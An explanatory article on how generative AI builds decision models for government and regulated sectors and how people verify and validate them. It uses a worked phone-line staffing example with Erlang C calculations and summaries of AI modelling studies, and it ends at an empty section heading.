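# Human expertise and the checking of AI-built decision models in government and regulated industries

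## What decision models are and how AI builds them

A decision model is a set of data, assumptions and calculations that produces estimates used to make a decision. Most are spreadsheets or computer programs. Governments use them to divide money between schools, forecast demand for hospital beds and estimate what a policy would cost before adopting it. Banks and health agencies have their own. Building one used to take a trained analyst days or months. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write text and code on request, and a person who has never studied modelling can now use them to produce a working model in an afternoon. That makes it less obvious why an organisation should employ its own modellers and who would notice if a model were wrong.

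### Examples and basic terms

England's Department for Education calculates schools' allocations with a national funding formula. HM Treasury uses a different kind of model, a microsimulation, for tax and benefits. It applies the rules to every household in a large survey and adds up the results. An official can change one rule, run the model again and see which households gain or lose.

Health agencies use cost-effectiveness models. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on which treatments are worth their price, reviews many of them. A common type, the Markov model, follows an imaginary group of patients through a few states of health, such as stable, worse and dead. In each period a given share of patients moves from one state to another. Each state has a cost and a quality-of-life weight, and from these the model adds up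 total costs and total quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The main result is a ratio:

extra cost of the new treatment ÷ extra QALYs it brings

A drug that costs £20,000 more per patient and adds 0.8 QALYs costs £25,000 per QALY gained. An agency compares that figure with the amount it is willing to pay per QALY.

A specification is the written statement of what a model is supposed to do. Verification means checking that the model meets its specification, and validation means checking that the model is suitable for the decision it will inform. The last two definitions follow *The AQuA Book* (2025), by the Government Analysis Function, the network of analysts across the British civil service. Suppose a specification requires multiplying each school's pupil count from last October by a fixed sum. Verification would catch a formula that used the wrong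 column. Validation is needed to catch that last October's count is a poor guide to next year in a fast-growing town, because a model that uses that count still meets its specification.

### How a model is made, and what AI does at each stage

Guides divide the work into different stages. The UK government's *Government functional standard GovS 010* (2025) has five, from the first conversation with the customer to sign-off. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, a University at Buffalo project that tests AI modelling tools, also use five but give more attention to the model's structure. The stages in both guides can be covered in six steps.

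To frame the question, the person who wants the answer and the analyst first agree on which decision is at stake, what the model should cover and how exact it has to be. They write this down as the specification. An AI system can help by turning a loose request into a draft outline or a list of building steps, but it cannot supply information that nobody has given it. NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025), an account of several trials with outside firms, notes that even a model built from scratch needs an outline to specify the population, the disease and the treatments. In NICE's own construction trial, people wrote that outline.

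Next the analyst chooses a structure, such as whether a disease should have three states or five, or whether a forecast should extend the recent trend or represent how infection passes between people. AI systems are good at turning a plain description of causes and effects into a diagram or a set of equations. *AI for System Dynamics*, a review of ten studies by Muthiah, Turan and El Sawah, found progress at this conceptual stage. Metcalf and Schoenberg gave two tasks to tools running on AI models from 2025 and early 2026. In one, the tools translated a description that used gibberish nouns, so that they could not rely on what they already knew. In the other, they read a short text about a real situation, such as a pandemic, and had to include the causal links that experts consider essential. The tools did much better at translating a structure that someone had described than at working out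 the structure themselves.

The next step is to find the data and decide what to assume where no number exists. In one of NICE's trials, the firm Value Analytics Labs used AI to adapt an American model of Alzheimer's disease to Britain. Experts chose five inputs to replace (the discount rate, background mortality, costs, quality-of-life weights and disease progression). The AI tool found British sources for each, then updated the code once people had settled on the sources. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because the model still runs. For *Important considerations in the selection of AI tools*, a conference abstract of November 2026, Hirst and Yakob asked two AI systems to rebuild the same published model of pain treatment. Both produced working versions, but one understated the costs because it had misinterpreted how long patients stay on the drug.

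AI has changed the work most at the stage of writing the calculation. In NICE's construction trial, the firm Estima Scientific gave an AI tool a Word document with the outline and a spreadsheet of inputs. The tool wrote a small piece of the model in the programming language R, ran it, read any error messages, checked that the result looked sensible and went on to the next piece. The run took 24 minutes with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer systems have long since overtaken, and produced about 1,500 lines of code. *The use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) in operations research* (Zhou and Sheu, 2025) reviews similar work beyond health economics, in optimisation, simulation and risk management.

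Some systems go further and search for a good model instead of writing one on request. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) describes a Google system called ERA. A language model writes a forecasting program, the computer scores it against data, and the search continues from the versions that score well. This works wherever a single number can measure success, but the result then depends heavily on that number.

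Testing is the fifth step. The analyst feeds the model inputs for which the right answer is obvious, such as a drug price of zero, and checks whether the outputs match. AI can write and run such tests. The Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI* (2026), a standard for the department's software engineers, lists widening test coverage and fixing defects among the uses it supports.

A test can mislead, though, as one test of ERA did. Its developers had it forecast American COVID-19 hospital admissions for a winter that was already over, and compared the results with the combined forecast of the hub that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates. ERA appeared to do 11% better, but hospitals correct their counts for weeks after first reporting them, and ERA had used the corrected counts while the hub's forecasters had seen only the early ones. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information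 leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the results by the size of the later corrections. They found that the two forecasts were about equally good where the counts had hardly changed, and concluded that access to the corrected counts explained virtually all of ERA's advantage.

The AI's first published test gave the wrong idea of how good its forecasting models were. The two people who showed this were disease modellers who knew how hospital data arrive. They cast no doubt on the method itself, and later results showed that it could build excellent forecasting models. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised system submitted its forecasts live in the 2025/26 season and topped the hub leaderboards for all three diseases it covered.

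The last step is reporting what the model found, what it assumed and how uncertain the answer is. AI does much of the drafting here too. *EpidemIQs* (2025) is a set of AI agents that reviews the literature, simulates an epidemic and writes a finished manuscript for about $1.57 a study. In the Estima trial, the tool wrote a technical report along with its code. The AI's totals differed noticeably from those of the original model, and Estima traced most of the gap to different assumptions, not to coding errors. The report stated those assumptions, so a reader who knew which ones to question could find them there.

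People still do part of the work. Henderson, Bilimoria and colleagues, in *Evaluating the impact of large language models*, logged the hours their consultancy spent on a new cancer model with AI help at most stages. The total was 68.5 hours, compared with an estimated 160 or so for a conventional build. This was one project, and nobody built the same model conventionally to test the estimate. Of the 68.5 hours, projecting survival beyond the end of the data took 13, linking the worksheets took 10 and gathering evidence on costs took 7.

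### AI-built models, black boxes and chatbot answers

People use the phrase "AI model" for several things that a reviewer would have to treat quite differently.

An AI-built model is a decision model that a person can read and run, and whose structure, formulas or code came wholly or mostly from a generative AI system. The R script from the Estima trial is one example. The AI system has no further role once the script is written. Anyone can open the file, find the line that calculates the cost of treatment, change it and run the model again. Running the same version with the same inputs gives the same result.

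A black box model is one whose inner workings nobody can see or easily understand, so people can examine only its inputs and outputs. Some are closed because a company keeps the code secret. Many others are trained models, which a computer has fitted to data without a person writing the rules. Some trained models, such as a short regression equation, are easy to read and are not black boxes. The Czech National Bank has a machine-learning model that forecasts quarterly economic growth with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). A reviewer has to judge a complex model like this mostly by its track record.

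A single program can contain both written rules and models fitted to data. PolicyEngine UK is an open-source simulation of British taxes and benefits, which the Treasury was exploring, but not using, when it published *HMT: Policy Engine UK* (2024). Its tax rules are ordinary code. To fill in income and wealth that the household survey misses, it uses random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, fitted to other datasets. A reviewer can read the line of code that applies a tax rate, but cannot find one that shows why the program gave a household a particular amount of investment income. The Treasury compared the program's final outputs with those of its existing model, but did not evaluate the random forest directly.

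A chatbot can also answer a policy question directly. Asked what a higher pension age would save, it gives a figure in a paragraph of text. Any explanation it adds is more generated text and need not match how it arrived at the figure. The same question may produce a different figure tomorrow. If the chatbot wrote and ran a program to get the figure, and the user keeps that program, the user has an AI-built model. Otherwise there is nothing to verify. For this reason, Metcalf and Schoenberg think AI should assist with public decisions by building an explicit simulation model, because analysts already have methods for examining such models in detail.

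The Government Analysis Function's AQuA Book notes that AI models usually count as black boxes. That is a fair description of ChatGPT, but not of a spreadsheet that ChatGPT wrote. People can read an AI-built model line by line because the whole calculation exists as written steps, such as the formulas in a spreadsheet's cells, separate from the system that produced it.

### An early account from the Cabinet Office

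A model can be readable without anyone having read it. James Ancell, head of foresight at the Cabinet Office's Joint Data and Analysis Centre, acknowledged this in *How AI will reshape government analysis*, a now-archived blog post from the Government Analysis Function. The undated post is probably from 2025, because it mentions as recent news the suggestion that ChatGPT had designed American tariffs.

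Ancell listed tools that often took less than a day to make with AI and needed no coding experience. They included fiscal models for exploring tax and spending trade-offs over time, and simulators in which users adjust variables and watch the outcomes change. He admitted that he could build tools quickly but did not "always fully grasp the underlying code", and he named skill fade among the risks. He did not say that any of these tools had informed a real decision, and he wanted experts to review another of his projects, a news monitor, before its output reached policymakers. His account is an early report of experiments, but it shows that someone in a government department can build a model without fully understanding it, even when all the code is open to view.

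Some administrations forbid staff from using AI-written code they don't understand. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *AI Governance Card*, for example, requires staff to understand such code fully, and to be able to explain how it works, before they commit it to a project. Such a rule can only be followed if staff have the skills to understand the code.

### Three positions

An organisation that depends on models its staff did not write and may not follow arguably needs its own modellers, people who could have built the model and can therefore see what is missing from it. Metcalf and Schoenberg lean this way in insisting that AI tools must complement human expertise, and the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hub* likewise leaves analysts responsible for validating what AI produces. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026)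 reports a related worry about overreliance, which veterans of economic policy voiced in October 2026 in reply to claims by the Harvard economist Jason Furman about AI's abilities in policy work. The obvious objection to employing modellers is the cost of hiring scarce specialists whom an organisation may need only a few times a year.

Others would rely on procedure, with a named owner for each model, a log of assumptions, a separate reviewer and a signature before use. They think a sound process catches errors no matter who runs it, and that outside experts can help when a case requires it. Britain already makes independent checking an official duty, and its standard for analysis applies to anyone who does such work for government, whether or not they are analysts. But a person who cannot follow the model may not be able to fill in the log or sign the form meaningfully.

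The newest view is that AI and automated tests will do the checking. A machine can run every test on every version of a model at a lower cost than any human reviewer, and the systems keep improving. NICE has already tried an AI checker on one of its own asthma models. Whether this approach works depends largely on whether an AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI that built the model, and on who decides what the tests should look for. In the COVID-19 case, the scoring ran as designed, but the inputs were at fault because the developers had let ERA forecast from corrected counts that nobody had at the time.

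## How a model is checked, step by step

Suppose a benefits office asks an AI system for a spreadsheet to plan the staffing of its phone line. The office specifies that the line takes 54 calls an hour, a call lasts 10 minutes on average, and the average wait should be no more than three minutes. The office has ten staff and wants to know whether they are enough.

The AI-built model multiplies 54 calls an hour by 10 minutes per call to get 540 minutes of work, then divides by the 600 minutes that ten people can work in an hour. The result is that staff would be busy 90% of the time, and the model labels ten staff "sufficient" because this figure is below 100%. The model has two serious faults, although its arithmetic is correct and anyone can read the formula. It never calculates how long callers wait, so it does not meet its specification. The specification also leaves out something important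 about the calls, so even a model that met it would produce bad advice for the office.

### How long the callers wait

Calls arrive at uneven intervals. The average is nine calls every ten minutes, but there may be five in one ten-minute period and 14 in another, and staff who are busy 90% of the time have little time to catch up after a rush. The Erlang C formula, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century, gives the share of callers who have to wait. Its inputs are the number of staff, c, and the workload, a, which is calls per hour multiplied by the length of a call in hours. Here c is 10 and a is 54 × 10/60 = 9.

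Q = (a^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

share of callers who wait = Q ÷ (1 + a + a^2/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + Q)

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, down to 1, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Each term in the brackets before Q is a weight for one state of the phone line: 1 for nobody busy, a for one person busy, a^2/2! for two, and so on up to nine. Q is the combined weight of all the states in which all ten people are busy, with any number of callers waiting, including none. The formula therefore gives the share of time when nobody is free to answer. When calls arrive at random, that is also the share of callers who have to wait.

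For the phone line, the weights of the states in which someone is free add up to about 4,760, and Q is about 9,609. Dividing 9,609 by the total of 14,369 gives 0.67, so about 67% of callers wait. The average wait follows from a second formula:

average wait = share who wait ÷ (calls the staff can handle in an hour − calls that arrive in an hour)

Ten staff can handle 60 calls an hour, so the average wait is 0.67 ÷ (60 − 54) hours, or about 6.7 minutes. This average includes the third of callers who get straight through. Those who have to wait spend ten minutes in the queue on average. Ten staff therefore miss the three-minute target, but an eleventh would cut the average wait to 2.2 minutes.

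These results assume that calls arrive at random around a steady average rate, that call lengths vary widely (many short calls and a few long ones), and that nobody hangs up. Real callers do hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone else but isn't a sign of good service.

### Kinds of error and what reveals them

The missing waiting-time calculation is one of several kinds of error a reviewer might look for. The table gives an example of each for a phone line.

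| Kind of error | Example | Checks that can reveal it | What the reviewer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding slip | A formula reads the wrong cell or treats minutes as hours | Reading the formulas, checking units, trying extreme values | How to read the spreadsheet or code, and roughly how big the answer should be |
| Wrong formula | The model calculates how busy staff are when the office asked how long callers wait | Rebuilding the calculation from the specification, or comparing it with a known result | The theory of the subject, in this case how queues behave |
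| Bad data | The 10 minutes leaves out the time staff spend writing notes after a call | Tracing figures to their source, looking for odd values | How the organisation defines and collects its data |
| Wrong assumption | The model spreads calls evenly over the day | Plotting the data, comparing results with past outcomes, asking people who know the service | What the method assumes, and how the service really works |
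| Wrong question | The office asks how many staff it needs when most callers are chasing late payments | Going back over the decision with the person who asked for the model | The policy, and what else the office could do |
| Use beyond the model's purpose | The office uses the model for the week when benefit rates change | Comparing the new use with the conditions under which someone tested the model | The limits of the method and of the earlier tests |

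A good programmer who knew nothing about queues or benefits could find coding errors but little else. The cause of a failed test can also be hard to identify. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, notes that errors found while testing the program may come from the data or from the idea behind the model. He also stresses that a model can be valid under some conditions and invalid under others, so a reviewer has to judge it separately for each question it will be used to answer. For the same reason, *Quality Assurance*, the modelling guidance of Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), requires a new sign-off when someone uses a model for a new purpose.

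Glover (2014), in *Verification and Validation for the AQuA Book*, writes that errors often go back to how analysts first conceived the work. He also reports an exercise in which experienced civil service analysts attributed 80% of errors to the process of the work and 20% to its content. These figures are based on the analysts' experience rather than a count of errors, but they are a reason to take procedure seriously.

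A single review can check a model against both its specification and its purpose. The Government Actuary's Department (GAD) did this for Reclaim Fund Limited, which passes money from dormant bank accounts to good causes. GAD verified that the fund's model followed its specification and assessed whether the data processing, method and assumptions suited its purpose.

### Six families of verification technique

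The Government Analysis Function's AQuA Book sorts verification techniques into six families. The families come from *Guidelines for Selecting and Using Simulation Model Verification Techniques* (1989), in which Whitner and Balci explained software engineers' methods to people who build simulations. A reviewer can try all six on the phone-line model.

In informal analysis, people check the model by reading it and reasoning about it. A reviewer does this alone, or the builder explains the model line by line to a group. Someone who compared the phone-line formula with the specification might notice that the three-minute target was missing, though a reader who assumed that 90% busy meant 10% to spare would probably overlook it.

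Static analysis examines a model without running it, often with a software tool. It can find a number typed over a formula, or an input that nothing uses. If the AI system had put the three-minute target in its own cell, a tool could have flagged that no formula referred to that cell, but it would not have identified which formula was missing.

In dynamic analysis the reviewer runs the model and looks at the results. A unit test checks one small part, an integration test checks that the parts work together, and a stress test applies an extreme load. The phone-line model passes the obvious tests. It correctly reports that staff are 0% busy with no calls, and 200% busy and "insufficient" with 120 calls.

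Symbolic analysis replaces the numbers with symbols and follows them from input to output. With r calls an hour, m minutes a call and s staff, the model's result is r × m ÷ (60 × s), so doubling both the calls and the staff leaves it unchanged. That is correct for how busy staff are but wrong for how long callers wait, because somebody in a larger team is likely to come free sooner. Ten staff who take 54 calls an hour and twenty who take 108 are both 90% busy, but by Erlang C the average wait is 6.7 minutes with ten staff and 2.8 with twenty. A reviewer who knew this would see that the model could not be measuring service to callers.

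Constraint analysis sets conditions that must always hold and checks them while the model runs. *Verification and validation*, an online tutorial for people who simulate health services, gives the example that the number of patients in the system must equal arrivals minus departures. A reviewer who tried to write that condition for the phone-line spreadsheet would find that it has no callers to count.

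Formal analysis uses logic or mathematics to prove that a model is correct. This is rarely practical for a whole decision model, but simple queues have exact solutions, such as Erlang C. The tutorial recommends building a simple version of a simulation and comparing it with such a solution before adding detail. A reviewer can do this only if they recognise the problem as a queue and know that a solution exists.

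The boundaries between the families are partly a matter of taste. In a later set of lecture slides, *Verification, Validation, and Testing Techniques*, Balci groups more than 75 techniques into only four families.

### Units, extreme values and sensitivity

Much everyday reviewing consists of a few simple tests. To check units, the reviewer writes the unit beside each number and sees whether the units cancel. Calls per hour times minutes per call gives minutes of work per hour, and dividing by the minutes staff have available per hour leaves a plain percentage. The phone-line model passes this test, but the test is still worth doing because mixing minutes, hours and days is a common mistake in simulation code and can make an answer wrong by a factor of 60.

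For extreme values, the tutorial on health simulations recommends testing inputs just below, exactly at and just above any limit, as well as very heavy and very light loads. In the phone-line model, the limit for ten staff is 60 calls an hour. At 61 calls, the model correctly reports "insufficient". At 59, it reports that staff are 98% busy and that ten are sufficient. A reviewer who doesn't know what should happen near the limit would record a pass. Someone who has studied queues could reject the model on the same output, because they would expect waits to rise sharply well before the limit. By Erlang C, the average wait at 59 calls an hour would eventually reach nearly an hour.

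A sensitivity test changes one input at a time to see how much the result changes. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending for Parliament, suggests in its *Framework to review models* (2022) changing each assumption by a standard amount such as 1%, or moving it from the lowest to the highest plausible value. With 5% more calls, the phone-line model's result rises only from 90% to 94.5%, but the average wait more than doubles, from 6.7 minutes to about 15. The test doesn't reveal the longer wait because it measures changes in the model's output, and this model outputs the wrong quantity.

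### An independent rebuild

A reviewer can also rebuild the model from its specification and compare the results. The National Audit Office suggests doing this in different software or building a simplified version, and Sargent lists reprogramming the critical parts among the usual tests. If the results differ, at least one version must be wrong, and someone has to find out which.

Rebuilding the phone-line model catches the error only if the second builder starts from the specification. Someone who looks at the AI-built spreadsheet first may well repeat its division, get 90% and report that the versions agree. A builder who has only the specification has to work out how long callers wait, and might look up Erlang C or write a short program that simulates random calls and times each one. Either method would show that the average wait is more than double the target. This check is the most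 likely to catch a wrong formula, but it also requires the most skill from the reviewer, who has to be able to build the model.

The rebuild would not find the second fault, because both versions would take 54 calls an hour from the specification and share any problem with that figure. The office would then correct the formula, see that 11 staff bring the average wait down to 2.2 minutes, and have a model that meets its specification.

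### The morning queue

The line is open for eight hours a day. Suppose 66 calls arrive in each of the four morning hours and 42 in each of the four afternoon hours. The average is 54 an hour, as the specification states, but no single hour has 54 calls.

Ten staff can handle 60 calls an hour, so the queue grows by about six callers every hour in the morning. After four hours, about 24 people are waiting. Staff get through one call a minute between them, so someone who rings then will wait about 24 minutes. In the afternoon, staff can handle 18 more calls an hour than arrive, so they need about 80 minutes to clear the backlog. This simple flow approximation assumes that calls come in a steady stream, everyone is busy from the start of the day and nobody hangs up, so real mornings would be better or worse. Erlang C cannot give a figure for the morning because it only works when staff can handle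 more calls than arrive.

Adding an eleventh person does not solve the problem, because 11 staff can handle exactly 66 calls an hour, which leaves no slack in the morning to recover from a rush. Erlang C, applied separately to each half of the day, gives an average wait of about 2.3 minutes with 13 people in the morning and 1.9 minutes with nine in the afternoon. This schedule takes 88 hours of staff time a day, the same as 11 people working all day. The office could therefore meet its target at no extra cost by changing when people work, but its specification covered only the number of staff needed.

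This is a validation error, and a chart of calls by hour would reveal it. Sargent recommends plotting data to see whether they are stationary, meaning that their average and spread stay the same over time. A modeller would think to draw this chart because Erlang C assumes a steady rate of calls. The staff who answer the phones would not need it, since they already know how mornings differ from the rest of the day. Asking them whether the model and its results look right is called face validation, and here it would probably take the least effort of any check.

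When they frame the question, good modellers specify the conditions in which the problem occurs. Balci (1998), in *Verification, Validation and Testing*, describes a study of a road junction in Blacksburg, Virginia, where drivers had complained about long waits in the rush hour. The consultants wrote the rush hour into the study's objective, then fitted their model to rush-hour traffic. An average over the whole day would have hidden the long waits. They also considered a wide range of remedies, from new timings for the lights to extra lanes.

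Comparing a model with past outcomes is often a strong test, but for the phone line it could be misleading. Over the day, 432 calls of 10 minutes make 72 hours of work, and ten staff are on duty for a total of 80 hours. The office's records would show that staff were busy 90% of the time, the same figure the model gives. The reviewer would see a problem only by comparing waiting times hour by hour, and the office may never have recorded them. A new phone line would have no records. Sargent thinks that high confidence in a model is usually impossible when nobody can collect data on the real system.

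The sensitivity test has a similar weakness. If the reviewer tries the averages for quiet and busy days, say 50 and 58 calls an hour, even the original model rates ten staff as sufficient every time. With the quietest and busiest hours instead, the result is "insufficient" at 66 calls an hour. The framework's advice to use the plausible range is sound, but only someone who knows the service can say what that range is.

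Validation tends to be harder than verification. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, considers verification typically more straightforward and focuses on validation when it assesses calculation methods.

### Checks that miss both faults

A careful administrator with no training in modelling could complete much of a standard review of the original phone-line model. The following checks come from DESNZ and National Audit Office guidance, and the model passes all of them.

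- The specification exists and has a signature.
- The data log lists 54 calls and 10 minutes, with the phone system as the source, and both figures match the source.
- The assumptions log records that the model uses average call volumes, and a manager has signed it.
- No cell shows an error message, and every label has a unit.
- The file has a version number, a named owner and a user guide.
- The result agrees with last month's records, in which staff were busy 90% of the time.
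- The reviewer can describe the model in everyday words, as the work that comes in divided by the time staff have.

Each of these is useful. The independent rebuild depends on a written specification, and the note about average call volumes gives a later reader something to question. But they show only that the paperwork is complete and that the model follows its formulas. DESNZ tells its analysts that passing an audit is more about showing that they followed the right processes than about proving the model correct.

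Neither body suggests that such checks are enough. The National Audit Office asks at the outset whether the review needs specialised skills. DESNZ says the reviewer should ideally know both the technique and the subject, though it admits that such people are hard to find. DESNZ also prioritises checks by the time available. It includes reviews of the user guide and formatting only when there are at least two days. With half a day or less, the first item is a quick check of the approach with another analyst or an expert in the area. That might have been enough for the phone line, because an analyst who knew about queues would have asked about waiting times and a supervisor from the phone line would have asked about mornings.

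### Simulation code and an inspectable description

Erlang C would not be much help if the office also wanted to allow for lunch breaks, callers who give up and staff who can answer only some questions. A modeller would instead write a discrete-event simulation, a program that generates random calls, moves each caller through the queue and records what happens. AI systems can write such programs, but the results are difficult to check.

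A simulation is harder to check than an optimisation model, which searches for the best choice within a set of rules, such as the cheapest rota that puts enough people on every shift. A reviewer can test the rota against each rule and add up its cost. If someone finds a cheaper rota that also obeys the rules, the first answer was wrong. These tests catch many mistakes, though they do not prove that the rules are the right ones. A simulation, however, might report an average wait of 4.1 minutes, and nothing about that number shows whether it is right. A program that sometimes gave a caller to a clerk who was already busy would still run, but the waits it reported would be a little too short. To find the mistake, the reviewer needs a formula, a second model or real records to compare with. Because the calls are random, the reviewer also has to decide whether a small difference is just chance.

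Monks, Harper and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks*, describe the problem in much the same way. They add that an AI system given the same request twice may write two materially different programs, so a reviewer who checks one learns little about the next. In July 2026 they published Sketch2DES, a workflow in which the AI systems write no simulation code.

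The user starts with a drawing of the queue, which can be a photograph of a pencil sketch. An AI model that can read images describes the drawing under fixed headings, such as activities, staff numbers and routes. A second AI model turns the description into JSON, a plain text format that lists each item with its value. Software then checks that the JSON is complete and valid, for example that the probabilities of the routes out of each step add up to one. If the check fails, the software returns the error message to the AI model, which can try again up to four times. An ordinary program with fixed rules then converts the JSON into a simulation, so the same JSON always produces the same simulation.

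A person can therefore check the model before it runs, without reading any code. The software also turns the list back into a diagram and tables so the user can compare them with the original sketch. The idea of an intermediate version is old. Balci's chapter describes a "communicative model", such as a flowchart or structured English, that several people can judge against the real system before anyone programs it. AI can now write such a version from a sketch in under a minute.

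One of their examples resembles the benefits line. An urgent care centre receives 100 calls an hour. Each caller spends 5 to 10 minutes with one of 13 operators, and 40% then go on to one of 11 nurses. The researchers independently rebuilt the model by hand in a different simulation package. The average wait for an operator was 3.79 minutes in the AI version and 3.71 in the handwritten one, and they found no statistically significant difference on any of six measures. For another network, which was simple enough to solve exactly, the simulation matched the formulas on all nine measures.

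They then ran the whole process 50 times on each of eight diagrams, without human checks, and it produced the right model in 388 of the 400 runs. Most of the errors came from misreading the diagrams. On hand-drawn ones, the AI sometimes mistook where an arrow pointed when a route looped back, and on the largest, which had ten steps, it sometimes gave a step the wrong arrival rate. Every run finished, so all 12 wrong models had passed the automatic check. A reviewer comparing the sketch with the description could have caught a misplaced arrow. The researchers also suggest running the process twice and asking a person to look wherever the two lists differ.

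The researchers supplied the diagrams themselves, and they expect real sketches to be less complete and more ambiguous. They also did not test whether people with little modelling experience can use the descriptions to find errors. Monks and colleagues point out that a list can follow every rule of the format and still misrepresent the real system.

If the benefits office had used this workflow, the simulation would have counted the people waiting and shown that ten staff were too few. The list would also have included a line giving the average time between calls as 1.1 minutes, with no mention of the time of day. A supervisor could object to that line, but an administrator who had never worked on the phones might see nothing wrong with it. A modeller would still have to correct the model, because the format cannot yet represent staff schedules such as 13 people in the morning and nine in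 the afternoon.

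## How well AI builds and checks models

In the Sketch2DES trial, AI nearly always turned a drawing of a queue into the right simulation, but the researchers had already decided what to draw. AI does less well when it has to choose the structure, write the equations or repair a faulty model. Scores differ so much between tasks that a single figure for AI's modelling ability would mean little.

### The BEAMS tests

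BEAMS covers system dynamics, which models a problem as stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, such as the number of people on a waiting list. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, such as new referrals per week. In May 2026 Metcalf and Schoenberg published results for three tools: one that draws diagrams of causes and effects, one that builds full models with equations, and one, called Seldon, that discusses a model with its user. Each tool is a layer of software around a general AI system such as Claude or Gemini, and Metcalf and Schoenberg ran all three tools with the same seven systems.

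The table gives the number of tests of each kind.

| Task | Diagram tool | Equation tool | Discussion tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a plain description into a model | 24 | 9 | – |
| Add links to an existing model without breaking it | 8 | 9 | – |
| Include the causal links that experts consider essential | 3 | 3 | – |
| Follow instructions, such as a minimum number of variables | 18 | 18 | – |
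| Explain why a model behaves as it does | – | – | 6 |
| List the steps needed to build a model | – | – | 4 |
| Deal with known errors in a model | – | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 53 | 46 | 17 |

Every test is pass or fail. When a tool adds links to an existing model, for example, it must include each new link exactly once, keep all the old ones and invent none. For the lists of building steps, another AI system judges whether the answer covers every step that experts wrote down. The overall score is the number of tests passed divided by the total, so translation and following instructions make up more than half of the equation tool's score. Some categories have so few tests that one extra pass adds 33 percentage points to a score for essential causal links and 14 points to a score for errors.

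The diagram tool passed 72% to 89% of its tests, depending on the AI system used, and the discussion tool passed 65% to 94%. The equation tool passed only 52% to 63%. It was good at translation (78% to 89%) but passed only a third to two-thirds of the tests on following instructions. The weak results on instructions are a concern for anyone who gives an AI system a specification, because a specification is largely a list of instructions.

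### Explaining an error and repairing it

The equation tool did worst on the error tests. Metcalf and Schoenberg tested both it and the discussion tool on models that contained the same known mistakes. The scores below are passes out of seven.

| AI system | Equation tool | Discussion tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 5 |
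| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 6 |

In total, the equation tool had 11 passes out of 49 and the discussion tool had 43. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test in one tool and none in the other, so a lack of knowledge about modelling errors cannot explain the gap. How the tool presents the task and the answer format it requires must matter a great deal. The discussion tool replies in ordinary prose, while the equation tool has to produce its answer in a strict format that software can read, with every variable and equation in place. Metcalf and Schoenberg think AI systems are at their best when reorganising information they already have in front of them, and note that the systems tend to make a model bigger than the user wanted. They suggest passing the discussion tool's criticisms to the equation tool as a list of repairs, although they had not yet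 tested this.

The discussion tool's result is encouraging and more relevant to checking models, since a reviewer's main job is to find a fault and explain it. The equation tool's result is a reason to be cautious about asking the AI to check a model and fix its faults. Many users will find this request natural, but they get back a new file and may assume that the faults are gone.

With only seven tests, three passes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 82%. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because all seven AI systems did better in discussion. The tests also cover only errors in how someone wrote the model, which an expert can list in advance. They don't cover bad data or models that answer the wrong question. A tool fails if it misses a known error, but the published description mentions no penalty for false alarms, which would take up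 a real reviewer's time.

The AI systems in the table date from 2025 and early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The replacements would probably score higher, but within BEAMS, newer and more expensive systems were not consistently better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest system and one of the cheapest, ranked first with the diagram tool and second with the equation tool.

### Optimisation models that run and are wrong

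AI systems also turn written problems into optimisation models. The AI system writes down the choices, the quantity to minimise or maximise, and the rules, then passes these to a solver, an ordinary program that finds the best answer. Solvers are reliable, so the main risk is that the AI system translates the problem incorrectly.

Suppose the benefits office from the previous section wants the cheapest rota that puts at least 13 people on the phones in the morning and nine in the afternoon. A full day costs £120 and a half day £70. The office also wants half-day workers to make up no more than a quarter of the staff, but the AI system writes a rule that limits them to a quarter of the staff hours. The solver then returns a rota with nine people on full days and four on mornings only, at £1,360 a day, and marks it as optimal.

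The answer breaks the office's actual rule because the four half-day workers make up 31% of the 13 staff. It still looks right because the program ran, both halves of the day have enough people, and those four workers supply only 16 of the 88 hours, or 18%. The cheapest rota that obeys the rule has ten people on full days and three on mornings, and costs £1,410.

The wrong rota is cheaper because loosening or omitting a rule gives the solver more rotas to choose from, which can lower the cost of the best one but never raise it. A mistake of this kind therefore tends to look like a saving. A reviewer who tested the rota against the rules in the code would pass it, and so would an AI checker that had only the code. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to go back to the office's own description of its rules and count the people scheduled.

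A researcher can detect such mistakes by writing problems with known best answers, and here comparing £1,360 with £1,410 would reveal the mistake. An office working on a real problem has no known best answer to compare with.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, explain this more generally. A generative AI system produces a likely continuation of the text it has seen, while an operational decision has to satisfy hard constraints, such as a ward's capacity or the fact that one person cannot work two shifts at once. Writing a rule into a prompt does not enforce it. They argue that AI should propose decisions and that a separate mechanism with explicit constraints should determine which are allowed. This is a design argument without test scores, and it is a good one when someone has written the rules down correctly. In the rota example, though, the solver enforced the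 wrong hard constraint.

### Newer systems on spreadsheets and documents

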